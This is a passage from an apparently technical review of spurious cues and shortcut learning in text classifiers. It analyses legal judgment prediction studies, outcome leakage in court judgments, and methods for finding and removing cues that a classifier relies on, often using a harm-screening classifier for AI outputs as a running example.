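The paper reports no comparable test for the adversarially trained networks, such as inserting "represented" and checking whether the prediction still changes. It also does not report testing the finished encoders with new discriminators, which Elazar and Goldberg did. The evidence that the discriminators worked comes mainly from comparing the networks with legal experts.

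### Agreement with expert-marked paragraphs

For the binary task, the expert who had sorted the words also read a sample of cases and marked the paragraphs she thought pointed to a violation. The other tasks used 50 test cases annotated in an earlier study.

The researchers used *integrated gradients* to find the paragraphs that mattered most to a network. This method moves step by step from a blank input to the actual text and adds up how strongly the network's output responds to each word at each step. The researchers then combined the word scores into a score for each paragraph, adjusted for length. If the expert had marked ten paragraphs in a case, the researchers took the network's ten highest-scoring paragraphs and calculated what percentage of them the expert had also marked.

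The table gives the average percentage for each task. The p-values compare the last two versions of the network.

| Task | Random choice | Ordinary network | Numbers deleted | All discriminators | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, validation set | 38.7 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 44.4 | 0.164 |
| Binary, test set | 28.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 34.5 | 0.013 |
| Allegation | 36.7 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 44.8 | 0.031 |
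| Article violation | 36.7 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 46.0 | 0.008 |
| Violation given allegation | 36.7 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 44.9 | 0.071 |

On the binary test set, the ordinary network had a macro-F1 of 81 but chose the expert's paragraphs only 1.5 percentage points more often than chance. Deleting the paragraph numbers and adding the discriminators each raised agreement with the expert in every row. Each discriminator also helped alone, though less than all three together. The gains are small, however. With the discriminators, about three more of every hundred paragraphs chosen on the binary test set were ones the expert had marked.

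The statistical evidence is also limited. With five comparisons, a simple correction that keeps the combined false-positive risk to at most 5% requires a p-value below 0.01 for each, and only the result for article violation meets that standard. The last three rows use the same 50 cases, so they are not independent evidence. For the binary task, the appendix describes 25 annotated cases in each set, but the discussion of the p-values gives the number as 50.

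The binary sample may also have favoured the discriminators. Of the 25 cases in each set, 20 were violations, and the researchers chose them so that half contained "represented". In the training data, only 17% of violation cases contained the word. The sample therefore had an unusually large share of cases in which the word pointed to the wrong label, and removing the cue should help most in those cases.

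The expert also rated highlighted versions of 40 cases from the fourth task, shown in an order that didn't reveal which network had produced the highlights. On a scale from −2 to 2, her average rating for whether the highlighted words were sufficient to reach the prediction rose from 0.15 to 0.55 with the discriminators. Her average rating for how well the network avoided irrelevant words rose from 0.475 to 0.625. Without discriminators, the highlights tended to fall on scattered single words and the beginnings of sentences. The researchers suspect that this network was counting sentences, which would be a way to measure length. With discriminators, the highlights covered longer passages and sentence beginnings mattered less.

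### How much agreement with an expert can prove

In the binary task, the expert who marked the paragraphs also decided which words were spurious. Higher agreement between the network and her markings could partly mean that the network had moved towards her personal view of the law. That can't explain the similar gains on the other tasks, which used annotations from an earlier study. But the annotators in that study looked for paragraphs that supported the applicant's allegations, which may differ from those that explain why the court found a violation.

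A single expert's choices also don't show how closely a good classifier should match them. To investigate this, Xu and colleagues had two experts annotate the same 40 cases. One was the expert from the 2022 study, and the other was a law professor who had been a trainee at the court. For each article an applicant had invoked, the experts predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. This gave 76 case-article pairs.

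The researchers measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of words on which the experts agreed, including words that neither highlighted, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa averaged 0.24 over the 76 pairs and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56.

The average case had 2,764 words, of which one expert highlighted 485 and the other 373. At those lengths, a kappa of 0.24 corresponds to an overlap of roughly 150 words, compared with about 65 by chance. Each expert would then have left out more than half of the words the other highlighted. This estimate ignores the study's special treatment of very common words.

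Some of the disagreement came from unclear instructions. The court's database often lists only an applicant's main allegations, and the researchers added missing ones by hand in about a quarter of the cases they sampled. Agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.09 for the added allegations and 0.28 for the rest. It was also lower for cases with more paragraphs and for Article 6, which has many parts that the annotation task did not distinguish. Better instructions might therefore raise agreement. But the Convention is abstract by design, and more than one line of argument can often justify the same outcome.

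Agreement between a classifier and an expert was lower still. Xu and colleagues tested six networks without adversarial training. The networks' average kappa was about 0.12 with one expert and between 0.09 and 0.10 with the other. Three of the networks also received the text of the relevant Convention article, which raised micro-F1 (F1 pooled across all the articles) from about 66 to 74 but hardly changed agreement with the experts. So a more accurate classifier can still rely on different passages than a lawyer would.

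These kappa values aren't an upper limit for the percentages in the 2022 study, because they measure agreement on individual words and the percentages measure agreement on whole paragraphs. Two experts who highlight different words in the same paragraph would still agree at the paragraph level. The kappa values do suggest that some of the gap between the networks and the expert would remain even if every spurious cue were removed.

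Agreement on a paragraph also doesn't show that a classifier used it for the right reason. The experts in the 2023 study said they sometimes chose the same facts but interpreted them differently. A network could likewise select a paragraph about a man's detention because it contains a date that correlates with the label.

The method that identifies the important words may also introduce error. Namazov and colleagues tested several such methods on a LegalBERT classifier with an F1 of 0.77 on full texts. When they gave it only the words selected by integrated gradients, its F1 was 0.54, compared with 0.51 for randomly selected words. When they removed the selected words instead, F1 fell to 0.52, compared with 0.54 after random removal. By these measures, integrated gradients were little better than chance at finding the words the classifier needed. The method did better in a different test,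 in which the researchers retrained the classifier after removing words.

If integrated gradients were similarly inaccurate in the 2022 study, the low agreement scores may understate how often the networks used relevant passages. This would affect the comparison between networks less, since the same method scored all of them. But adversarial training could have changed how well the method worked, for example by spreading a network's reliance over longer passages.

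Namazov and colleagues also asked a legal expert to judge the passages that two other methods had extracted from ten cases. The passages neither supported the finding of a violation nor were sufficient to establish it in nine cases for one method and seven for the other. Many extracts were fragments such as "stated that, based", which no lawyer could evaluate. A second expert had selected fewer but longer passages, often whole paragraphs. The first expert's judgment therefore concerns the form of the extracts as well as the classifier's reasons, and it would be weak evidence that the classifier relied on any particular spurious cue.

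### Differences between groups of states

Hiding a state's identity from a classifier doesn't necessarily make it equally accurate for all states. In *FairLex*, Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) examined this with classifiers that predict which articles the court found a state had violated. They compared cases against Central and Eastern European states, which made up 80% of the training data, with cases against all other states.

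The paper's macro-F1 scores by region are inconsistent. One table gives 70.2 for Central and Eastern European states and 48.7 for the others. Another gives an average of 53.2 and a standard deviation of 8.3, which implies scores of 61.5 and 44.9. The gap is large in either case. The figures for the applicant's gender are also inconsistent. The text gives a difference of 16.2 points, but the tables show 60.6 for women and 54.4 for men, a difference of 6.2.

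The classifier's use of the country as a cue is only one possible reason for the gap between states. The class that the classifier predicted worst made up 57% of test cases against the other states, compared with 7% of those against Central and Eastern European states. The other states also had fewer training cases, and the mix of outcomes in their cases changed more between the training and test periods. A country discriminator does not correct these differences.

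Chalkidis and colleagues tried several methods for narrowing the gap, including adversarial training and group DRO. They applied group DRO to categories defined by the attribute alone, such as the two sets of states, without dividing them further by label. All of these methods sampled the categories equally often during training, so the fairest comparison is with equal sampling by itself:

| Method | Average macro-F1 | Macro-F1 for the weaker set of states |
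|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.2 | 44.9 |
| Equal sampling | 54.4 | 48.9 |
| Adversarial training | 53.8 | 47.9 |
| Group DRO | 55.0 | 49.8 |

Adversarial training did better than ordinary training but slightly worse than equal sampling, so the discriminator does not appear to have contributed to the improvement.

The study repeated the comparison for the gender and age of applicants to the court, and for seven attributes in data from the United States, Switzerland and China. Adversarial training improved the score of the weakest category over ordinary training for only one of the ten attributes, the accused state, while group DRO did so for four. In US Supreme Court cases, where the classifier identified the area of law and the attribute was whether the decision was liberal or conservative, adversarial training reduced average macro-F1 from 78.1 to 41.0. The spread between the two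 categories fell from 1.6 to 0.8, but only because the classifier had become much worse at both. Too large a value of λ could have caused the drop in performance, as it did in one of Elazar and Goldberg's experiments.

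## Outcome-revealing language in judgments written after the decision

Court staff finalise the text of a human rights case after the decision, so even a facts section that never states the outcome can contain leakage, which is information that would not exist until the outcome was known. Removing paragraph numbers and words such as "represented" may not remove this leakage.

Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, explain how this happens. The two sides usually give different accounts and revise them in reply to each other, and witnesses may change their evidence at the hearing. If the facts are in dispute, the court decides which account to accept. It then sets out only the facts that bear on the legal rules it considers relevant. A lawyer advising a client before the hearing doesn't know what the court will accept or leave out.

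*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Chinese landlord who sued a restaurant for unpaid rent. The restaurant's evidence indicated that it moved out on May 31, while the landlord's evidence indicated that it stayed until at least July 7. The judge accepted the landlord's account, so the restaurant owed rent for June. A classifier that reads the judge's version of the facts does not have to predict how the judge will resolve the dispute over the move-out date.

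### Classifying and forecasting

In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) distinguish *classifying* decided cases from *forecasting* pending ones, which uses only text written before the decision. A system that reads text written afterwards is classifying, even if it was trained on cases up to 2018 and tested on cases from 2019. Splitting the data by date keeps later cases out of training but doesn't remove leakage from the test texts.

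Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers on predicting court decisions and found only 12 that used data suitable for forecasting. They accept training on published judgments but insist on testing with text that was available before the decision. According to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), leakage affects hundreds of papers across scientific fields.

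What counts as leakage depends on when someone would use the prediction. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) forecast whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle after each filing in 102,721 US civil cases. They excluded the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date, but kept rulings on earlier motions because a litigant would know about those. They calculated the win rates of judges, law firms and similar cases only from cases resolved before the case in question began.

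On the most recent 20% of cases, the model's forecasts were correct 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. When the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right at least 95% of the time, but this happened for only about one document in twenty.

### The same cases before and after judgment

Medvedeva and colleagues measured the difference between the two tasks using *communicated cases* from the European Court of Human Rights. Before the court examines the merits of some complaints, it sends the government a summary of the applicant's account and a list of questions, often years before the judgment. The researchers matched these documents to the later decisions, then trained one set of classifiers on the communicated cases and another on the facts sections of the judgments for the same cases. Both sets were trained to predict whether the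 court had found a violation of at least one article.

They used three models: a linear classifier that uses sequences of one to five words, LegalBERT, and H-BERT, which encodes each fact separately and then combines the encodings. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage. "Before" means the communicated case and "after" means the facts section of the judgment.

| Test year | Linear, before | Linear, after | H-BERT, before | H-BERT, after | LegalBERT, before | LegalBERT, after |
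|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 64 | 75 | 66 | 82 | 58 | 82 |
| 2017 | 65 | 78 | 66 | 84 | 64 | 84 |
| 2018 | 66 | 78 | 67 | 83 | 64 | 86 |
| 2019 | 65 | 79 | 64 | 92 | 60 | 90 |
| 2020 | 61 | 62 | 60 | 56 | 57 | 57 |

From 2016 to 2019, every model did much better on the judgments than on the communicated cases. For 2019, H-BERT's accuracy was 92% on the judgments and 65% on the communicated cases, where always predicting a violation would have been right 58% of the time. H-BERT, the larger model, also beat the linear classifier by 5 to 13 points in those years when classifying judgments, but by no more than 2 points when forecasting the outcomes of communicated cases.

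The extra length of the judgments does not explain the gap. Their facts sections averaged 2,000 words, compared with 1,800 for the communicated cases. When the researchers trimmed the facts sections to match, the linear classifier scored 83 for 2019 and 77 for 2018, about as well as before.

Missing evidence could explain some of the performance gap between communicated cases and judgments. A communicated case gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment also reflects the state's reply. That reply exists before the decision, so a classifier that benefits from it isn't necessarily using leakage.

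Document layout may also have contributed. Medvedeva and colleagues labelled complaints as non-violations if the court had rejected them as inadmissible on their merits. In the data that T.Y.S.S and colleagues used, the layout of inadmissible cases revealed the label. Medvedeva and colleagues do not report how many of their cases were inadmissible or test for this cue.

The linear classifier's weights are consistent with the use of set phrases. Its 100 most important features averaged 2.5 words in the judgments and 1.4 words in the communicated cases. But this doesn't establish that the longer phrases revealed the outcome.

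The results for 2020 remain unexplained. The classifiers that read judgments suddenly missed more than half of the violations. A cue that no longer matched the label could cause such a drop, but the researchers found no unusual change in the length, vocabulary or format of the judgments, or in the mix of states.

Liu and colleagues found a smaller gap in 657 Chinese civil cases. They asked language models whether the court had fully supported, partly supported or rejected each claim. GPT-4o was right for 55.8% of claims when given the facts found by the judge and 50.7% when given the parties' evidence. The gap may be smaller because the researchers prompted the models without training them on these cases, so the models could not learn which phrases went with which outcome. The researchers also extracted the lists of evidence from the judgments, so even the evidence descriptions were written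 after the decision.

### Leakage in employment tribunal cases

Researchers can rarely obtain large numbers of documents written before a decision, so Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues tried to find and remove the leakage in published judgments (*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, 2026). They used 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which decides disputes over matters such as unfair dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages.

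For each claim, the classifiers received a short description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts averaging about 80 tokens, rather than the whole judgment. Language models produced both from the judgment, and the prompt for the summaries was designed to exclude statements of the outcome. The labels were "win", "loss" and "other", with "other" covering results such as an order to submit more evidence. A language model labelled the 32,030 training claims, and an expert who read the full judgments labelled the 1,128 test claims. No judgment had claims in both sets.

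Two law PhD students who specialised in employment law predicted the outcomes of the test claims from the same descriptions and summaries. Their macro-F1 was about 51, compared with 62.3 for the best classifier. Watson and colleagues caution that this does not show that the classifier is better at legal reasoning. The students had no set of labelled examples to learn from, and their instructions allowed about a minute and a half per claim.

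The students also marked claims whose text revealed the outcome, and 289 claims (25.6%) were marked by at least one student. All but one of the standard classifiers did better on these claims than on the rest. The exception used only single words, and Watson and colleagues suggest that it could not recognise phrases such as "was unfairly dismissed".

This comparison is only rough evidence of reliance on leakage, because the marked claims may have been easier for other reasons. The instructions also told the students to choose "none" if the text did not explicitly state the outcome, so claims labeled "none" may still contain subtler leakage.

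### Three tests of the suspected phrases

For a more direct test, Watson and colleagues used a linear classifier whose features were the 5,000 most common three-word phrases. They prompted DeepSeek, a language model, to classify whether each phrase could plausibly disclose the outcome, without giving it the labels or the classifier's weights. It marked 200 phrases (4%) as explicit or implicit leakage, including "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to".

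The researchers then compared four versions of the classifier:

| Training features | Test features | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| The 200 marked phrases | The 200 marked phrases | 56.07 |
| All 5,000 phrases | The 4,800 unmarked phrases | 60.85 |
| The 4,800 unmarked phrases | The 4,800 unmarked phrases | 61.62 |

Training a classifier on the marked phrases alone tests whether they contain enough information to predict the outcome. They evidently contain a lot. For comparison, a classifier that always predicted "loss" would have a macro-F1 of about 22 if the test set had the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset. But a high score doesn't show that the full classifier uses the marked phrases, since it could have learned to rely on other phrases.

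The score also doesn't show that all the marked phrases are leakage. The phrase "unauthorised deduction from" strongly predicted a win, but it seems to be the start of "unauthorised deduction from wages", a common type of claim that a worker could name on a claim form long before the hearing. The phrase may predict a win because such claims often succeed. Training on 200 equally common unmarked phrases would have shown whether the marked ones were unusually informative, but the paper reports no such comparison.

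Removing the phrases only at test time measures how much the finished classifier depends on them. Macro-F1 fell by 1.42 points, which would be a net loss of about 16 correct predictions out of 1,128 if macro-F1 behaved like accuracy. Watson and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that the classifier relied on leakage. The classifier did give unusually large weights to many of the marked phrases, but removing them lowered its score only slightly. By comparison, removing paragraph numbers at test time lowered the human rights classifier's score by about 30 points.

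The average may understate the effect on some claims. If all 16 lost predictions were among the 289 claims that the students had marked, accuracy on those claims would have fallen by about 6 percentage points. The test could also underestimate reliance on leakage because three-word phrases overlap. The words "the claimant failed to establish" contain "the claimant failed", "claimant failed to" and "failed to establish". If only "claimant failed to" is on the list, removing it leaves the other two, and either could still reveal the outcome.

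Such duplication would explain why the marked phrases predict well alone but removing them reduces performance so little. Core features could also explain this if the cases with outcome-revealing phrases were easy to predict from the rest of the text.

Removing the 200 phrases before training tests whether a classifier can learn without them. The retrained classifier scored 61.62, only 0.65 points below the original. Watson and colleagues conclude that models can extract "genuine legal signals" from judgments once the leakage is gone. The result supports only the narrower claim that these phrases are not necessary for a score of about 62, because the retrained classifier may rely instead on leakage that nobody marked. Similarly, in the human rights study, as researchers removed words, the decision trees used new ones on the same topics.

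### How reliable was the list?

A law professor and a law PhD candidate independently checked 30 of the phrases, ten that DeepSeek had classified as explicit leakage, ten as implicit leakage and ten as no leakage. The two reviewers agreed on whether a phrase was leakage for 22 of the 30 (73%). DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 20 phrases and with the professor on 16, compared with the average of 15 expected from a coin toss.

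Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since a phrase such as "respondents failed to" could introduce either a worker's allegation or the tribunal's finding. Watson and colleagues argue that the list doesn't have to be precise if it covers enough of the strong cues. This is a reasonable defence of the first two tests, but the retraining test depends on how much leakage the list missed.

The review provides little evidence about how many leakage phrases DeepSeek missed, because it covered only ten of the 4,800 phrases that DeepSeek had left unmarked. If 10% of those 4,800 were leakage, the list would be missing 480 phrases, more than twice as many as it contains, yet a random sample of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time.

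Even a complete list of outcome-revealing phrases would miss leakage through the choice of facts. The tribunal wrote each judgment to explain its decision, and a language model then summarised the facts from that judgment. A summary might mention an employer's missing disciplinary records because the tribunal relied on their absence to find a dismissal unfair. The summary could be neutrally worded and contain only facts that predate the hearing, but the selection of those facts would still point to the outcome.

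The score of 61.62 therefore does not measure how well the classifier would predict the outcomes of pending claims. To measure that, the researchers would need documents such as the worker's claim form and the employer's response, which are still largely inaccessible.

Watson and colleagues note that when a large language model is used as a predictor, its original training data may have included the published judgment or later commentary on it. Deleting phrases from the input would not remove what the model had memorised.

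### What the tests show for other classifiers

The same three tests work for any text classifier if the developer has a list of suspected cues. The results are most useful in combination:

| Score on the cues alone | Drop when removed at test time | Drop after retraining | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | Small | The classifier relied on the cues, but other features can replace them. |
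| High | Large | Large | The rest of the text predicts the label poorly, or the list includes core features. |
| High | Small | Small | Other features already provide much of the same information, as in the tribunal study. |
| Low | Small | Small | The listed cues matter little, but the classifier may rely on others. |

The classifier's performance may also drop sharply at test time because deleting words can produce texts unlike any in the training data. Deleting an equal number of similarly frequent phrases that are not suspected cues would help separate this effect from reliance on the cues.

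The tests cannot show whether the remaining features are core features or unlisted spurious cues, because the test data contain the same correlations as the training data. If the developer of the length-based output screen removed the phrase "In summary," from every response before training, the retrained screen could still score 95% by using length.

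## Finding cues that nobody has listed

Most of the methods described so far need a list of cues. In the human rights study, a lawyer sorted words taken from decision trees to make the list, and in the tribunal study a language model produced it. No algorithm can reliably find the cues from the training texts and labels alone, because the same texts and labels fit different accounts of which features are spurious.

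### Why texts and labels are not enough

Suppose a training set has 500 short harmless responses labelled 0 and 500 long harmful ones labelled 1. If the labels mark harm, length is a spurious cue. But the labels could also mark whether a response is too long for a phone screen, in which case length is the core feature and harmful content is the spurious cue. The training algorithm receives the same texts and labels either way, so it produces the same classifier. Any label that classifier gives a short harmful response will be wrong under one of the two meanings.

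Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that the problem doesn't require a perfect tie. They call a part of the data an *environment* if the cue has its own degree of correlation with the label there. The responses from one source could be an environment. A core feature predicts the label equally well in every environment, while a spurious cue does not. Their example has two features and two environments of equal size. With harmful content and length as the features, each one matches the label in these shares of responses:

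| Feature | Content is core: source A | Content is core: source B | Length is core: source A | Length is core: source B | Sources pooled, either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 75% | 75% | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Length | 80% | 90% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A developer who knows the source of each response can tell the two cases apart, because the core feature matches the label equally often in both sources. After the sources are pooled, the two cases are identical. In each, both features match the label in 63.75% of responses, only content does in 11.25%, only length does in 21.25%, and neither does in 3.75%.

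Lin and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general. If pooled data contain a spurious cue that correlates with the label, another process with different core features could have produced the same data. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives a similar proof for graph data and reports that two methods that tried to infer the environments did worse there than ordinary training.

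To test this, Lin and colleagues used images of handwritten 0s and 1s in red or green. In one version, shape was the core feature and colour the cue, and in the other the roles were reversed. Both training sets had the pooled percentages in the table, with shape in place of content and colour in place of length. In the test images, the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Knows the environments | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
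|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives extra weight to examples that the biased model gets wrong. In both versions, it relied on colour, as ordinary training did, while environment inference relied on shape. Only invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, did well in both.

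### Extra information that can settle the question

Developers often have no record of the environments, but they may have other information about each example, such as its date or location. Lin and colleagues use this information to divide the data into environments and train the classifier at the same time. For a given division, the training objective is

R(ω, Φ) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(ω, Φ) − Rₖ(ωₖ, Φ)]

Here Φ is the encoder, ω is a final layer shared by all environments, and ωₖ is a separate final layer fitted to environment k. R is the average loss, and Rₖ is the part of it that comes from environment k. If the separate layers do better than the shared one, the features relate to the label differently across environments, and the bracketed terms add a penalty. Training picks the division into environments that makes the penalty largest, and the encoder and shared layer that make the whole expression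 smallest.

In the first table's case where content is core, with the source of each response as the extra information, a screen that uses both features has a loss of 0.354 and a penalty of 0.0085. A screen that uses only content has a higher loss, 0.562, but no penalty. The content-only screen therefore has the lower objective only if λ is above about 24.

Under some technical assumptions, the method finds the core features if the extra information meets two conditions:

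- Once the core features are known, the extra information adds nothing to the prediction of the label.
- For every spurious cue, the extra information allows some division of the data in which the cue's relation to the label changes.

Lin and colleagues prove that both conditions are also necessary. The method will miss a cue whose correlation with the label does not change with the extra information. For an output screen, the collection date might serve as this information, but not if reviewers became stricter over time. The date would then help predict the label even for responses with the same content, and the method could discard core features.

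In one experiment, the label was whether a celebrity was smiling and the cue was gender. The method did not receive gender, only other annotations such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. Its worst-case test accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as ordinary training, and rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation, which did receive gender, scored 75.0%. In an experiment on satellite data, location worked better than climate as the extra information. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fact that climate itself helps predict the type of land cover, which violates the first condition.

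### Which of two features a classifier adopts

When two features fit the training data equally well, the model and the training procedure determine which one the classifier uses. Researchers have measured which feature wins out for 37 features of text, including its language, whether it contains code and whether it gives harmful advice, mostly using a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. For each pair of features, they trained a classifier on texts in which the two always occurred together, then tested it on texts in which they conflicted. For example, a classifier trained to separate Spanish code from English prose grouped Spanish prose with Spanish code, so it was using the language of the text rather than the presence of code.

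The researchers gave each feature a single number, its *feature strength*, chosen so that

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

D(A, B) is the average log-odds that the classifier follows feature A when it conflicts with feature B, and s is a feature's strength. If A had a strength of 9 and B a strength of 4, the classifier would follow A with log-odds of 5, or odds of about 148 to 1. Strengths estimated from all the other pairs predicted which feature the classifier would follow in a new pair 92.4% of the time for a fully fine-tuned model and 96.5% of the time for a *linear probe*, a linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

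Features that affect the whole text, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest. Harmfulness, lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. So if harm always coincides with one of the stronger features in the training data, an output screen will probably learn that feature instead. Harmfulness was stronger relative to the other features in a model with 27 billion parameters. Length was not among the 37 features, so its strength is unknown.

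Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made a fine-tuned classifier rely on that feature more, but had little effect on a linear probe.

The researchers also trained classifiers on three of the four groups and tested them on the fourth, a setup similar to the original worked example, which had no short harmful responses. The classifiers handled the missing group correctly for 69% of pairs. They usually failed when the cue was more than about 12.7 log-odds units stronger than the intended feature, and most failures involved safety-related features such as lying. The three-group screen in the worked example might therefore learn to flag short harmful responses if length is not much stronger than harm.

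These results need confirmation on real data. A language model wrote the test passages, and AI agents ran most of the experiments, but no human reviewed their code in detail.

### Using a first model's errors

If a classifier learns the cue before the core feature, its early mistakes will mostly be examples that contradict the cue. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses this to find examples to upweight. The method (JTT) trains an ordinary classifier but stops early, before it can memorise the exceptions. It then collects the training examples that this classifier gets wrong and counts each of them several times when training a new classifier.

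In the original worked example, a classifier that has learned "long means harmful" gets the 50 long harmless responses wrong. Counting each of these nine times gives them the same total weight as the 450 long harmful ones, which is also what reweighting by group does.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the earlier group DRO results for comparison.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO |
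|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

The first classifier's errors did include many examples from the group that had the lowest accuracy under ordinary training. On CivilComments, that group made up 0.9% of the training data but 7.8% of the errors, and 96.9% of its examples were among the errors. On the bird photographs, replacing each error with a random example from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the benefit came mainly from the mix of groups among the errors rather than from the particular photographs the classifier got wrong.

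However, Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on the birds and 40.6% on hair colour, below the figures for ordinary training in the table. Only 119 labelled bird photographs were enough to reach 86.9%, but someone has to know what the cue is to label even one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Li and colleagues later chose all settings without group labels and found that JTT raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments only from 53.3% to 55.6%, and lowered it on hair colour from 50.5% to 42.1%.

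JTT will miss a cue that has no exceptions in the training data, because a classifier that relies on such a cue makes no errors. JTT also needs a first classifier that makes enough mistakes, and *UNMASK* left it out of the CivilComments comparison because the ordinary classifier was wrong on only about 3% of examples. Some of the errors may be mislabelled examples, and upweighting them would teach the new screen the wrong labels.

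*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) also begins with an ordinary classifier, but uses it to divide the data into environments. As *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes, the method gives each example a probability of belonging to one of two environments. It adjusts these probabilities so that the relation between the classifier's features and the label differs as much as possible between the two environments. It then trains a new classifier to use only features whose relation to the label is the same in both.

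For a screen that measures length, the most extreme division puts the 950 responses that fit the rule in one environment and the 50 exceptions in the other. Length predicts the label correctly for every response in the first environment and for none in the second, so the new classifier can't rely on it. But if the original classifier had learned to detect harmful content, the same procedure would separate the responses where content predicts the label from those where it doesn't, and the new classifier would avoid using content. This is why the method discarded colour in the coloured digits experiments even when colour was the core feature, since colour predicted the label better than shape did.

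Lin and colleagues require that the division add nothing once the core features are known, and they prove that letting the algorithm assign each example freely violates this condition. In one of their simulations, environment inference had a worst-case accuracy of 16.8%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 85.4% for their own method, which used the time of each example. They suspect that the original classifier had learned core features as well as the cue. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) warns that JTT can fail if its first model overfits, and that environment inference can fail if it infers the groups wrongly.

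Harmfulness has low feature strength, which suggests that an output screen's first classifier will often learn a cue, as both methods require. But that classifier's errors will mainly reveal the strongest cue. A weaker cue could remain in the second classifier, and nobody would know to test for it.

### Probing a trained classifier

In *ShortcutProbe* (2025), Zheng, Ye and Zhang look for cues in a trained classifier's representation. They assume that if the classifier makes the same prediction for examples with different labels, any features those examples share may be spurious. For example, a classifier that flags long responses whether or not they are harmful may be relying on length.

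The method needs a set of labelled examples that the classifier did not see in training. It learns a matrix A whose columns define a small part of the representation, and projects each representation v onto that part:

s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv

Training chooses A so that the final layer still gives the same verdict when it receives s in place of v. It also keeps s close to v, so that s remains relevant to the example. The method then freezes the encoder and retrains the final layer to minimise

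λ × L(v) ÷ L(s)

where L(v) is the loss on the full representations and L(s) is the loss on the projected ones. The ratio is small if the new layer classifies the full representations well but can't predict the label from the suspected cue.

Zheng and colleagues compared this method with JTT and with ordinary retraining of the final layer (DFR), using the same held-out data for all three. None of the methods received group labels, so DFR could balance the data only by class label.

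| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | DFR | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 80.3% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| Hair colour | 45.6% | 40.6% | 72.2% | 83.4% |
| MultiNLI | 67.0% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| CivilComments | 58.5% | 68.3% | 76.6% | 79.9% |

ShortcutProbe had the highest worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, but DFR achieved most of that improvement without looking for any cue. In a test on chest X-rays, ShortcutProbe also improved worst-group accuracy when A was random, so some of its benefit may come from the extra term in the objective rather than from finding the right cue.

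The held-out data have to contain exceptions to the cue. When Zheng and colleagues used the bird classifier's own training photographs, which it had mostly classified correctly, the method helped little. The method could also mistake a core feature for a cue. For example, a harmless chemistry lesson and instructions for a weapon might both contain precise technical detail, but a screen needs that detail to recognise the instructions. The developer could easily overlook this mistake, because the method outputs directions in the representation rather than a description such as "length".

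Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, assume instead that cues are smaller and more local than core features. They put a small network in front of an image classifier. Using reversed gradients, they train this network to repaint whatever the classifier relies on, with a penalty if it changes more than a small share of the image. In one test, each training image had a coloured dot that revealed its label. Accuracy on images without dots was 28.5% with ordinary training and 70.5% with the extra network. A classifier trained on images that never had dots reached 75.1%.

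The method helped less when the cue was a watermark across the whole image, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 61.0%. Müller and colleagues did not test it on text. A similar method for a classifier that screens AI outputs might find a stock phrase, but it would probably miss length, which is a property of the whole response.

### Proposing cues and testing them

A classifier may depend very little on a cue that predicts the label well, because other features give it the same information, as with the marked phrases in the tribunal study. The developer therefore needs to know both which cues are in the data and which of them the classifier uses.

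A developer can test whether a screen relies on a suspected cue by changing only that cue and scoring the same texts again. Suppose a screen gives long harmless responses an average harm probability of 70% and short harmless ones 20%. The gap might come from length, or the long responses might discuss more dangerous subjects, and comparing the two groups can't show which. If the developer shortens the long responses without changing their content and their average drops to 30%, the screen relies on length. If the average stays at 70%, something else caused the high scores.

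*UNMASK* automates the search for cues and this kind of test:

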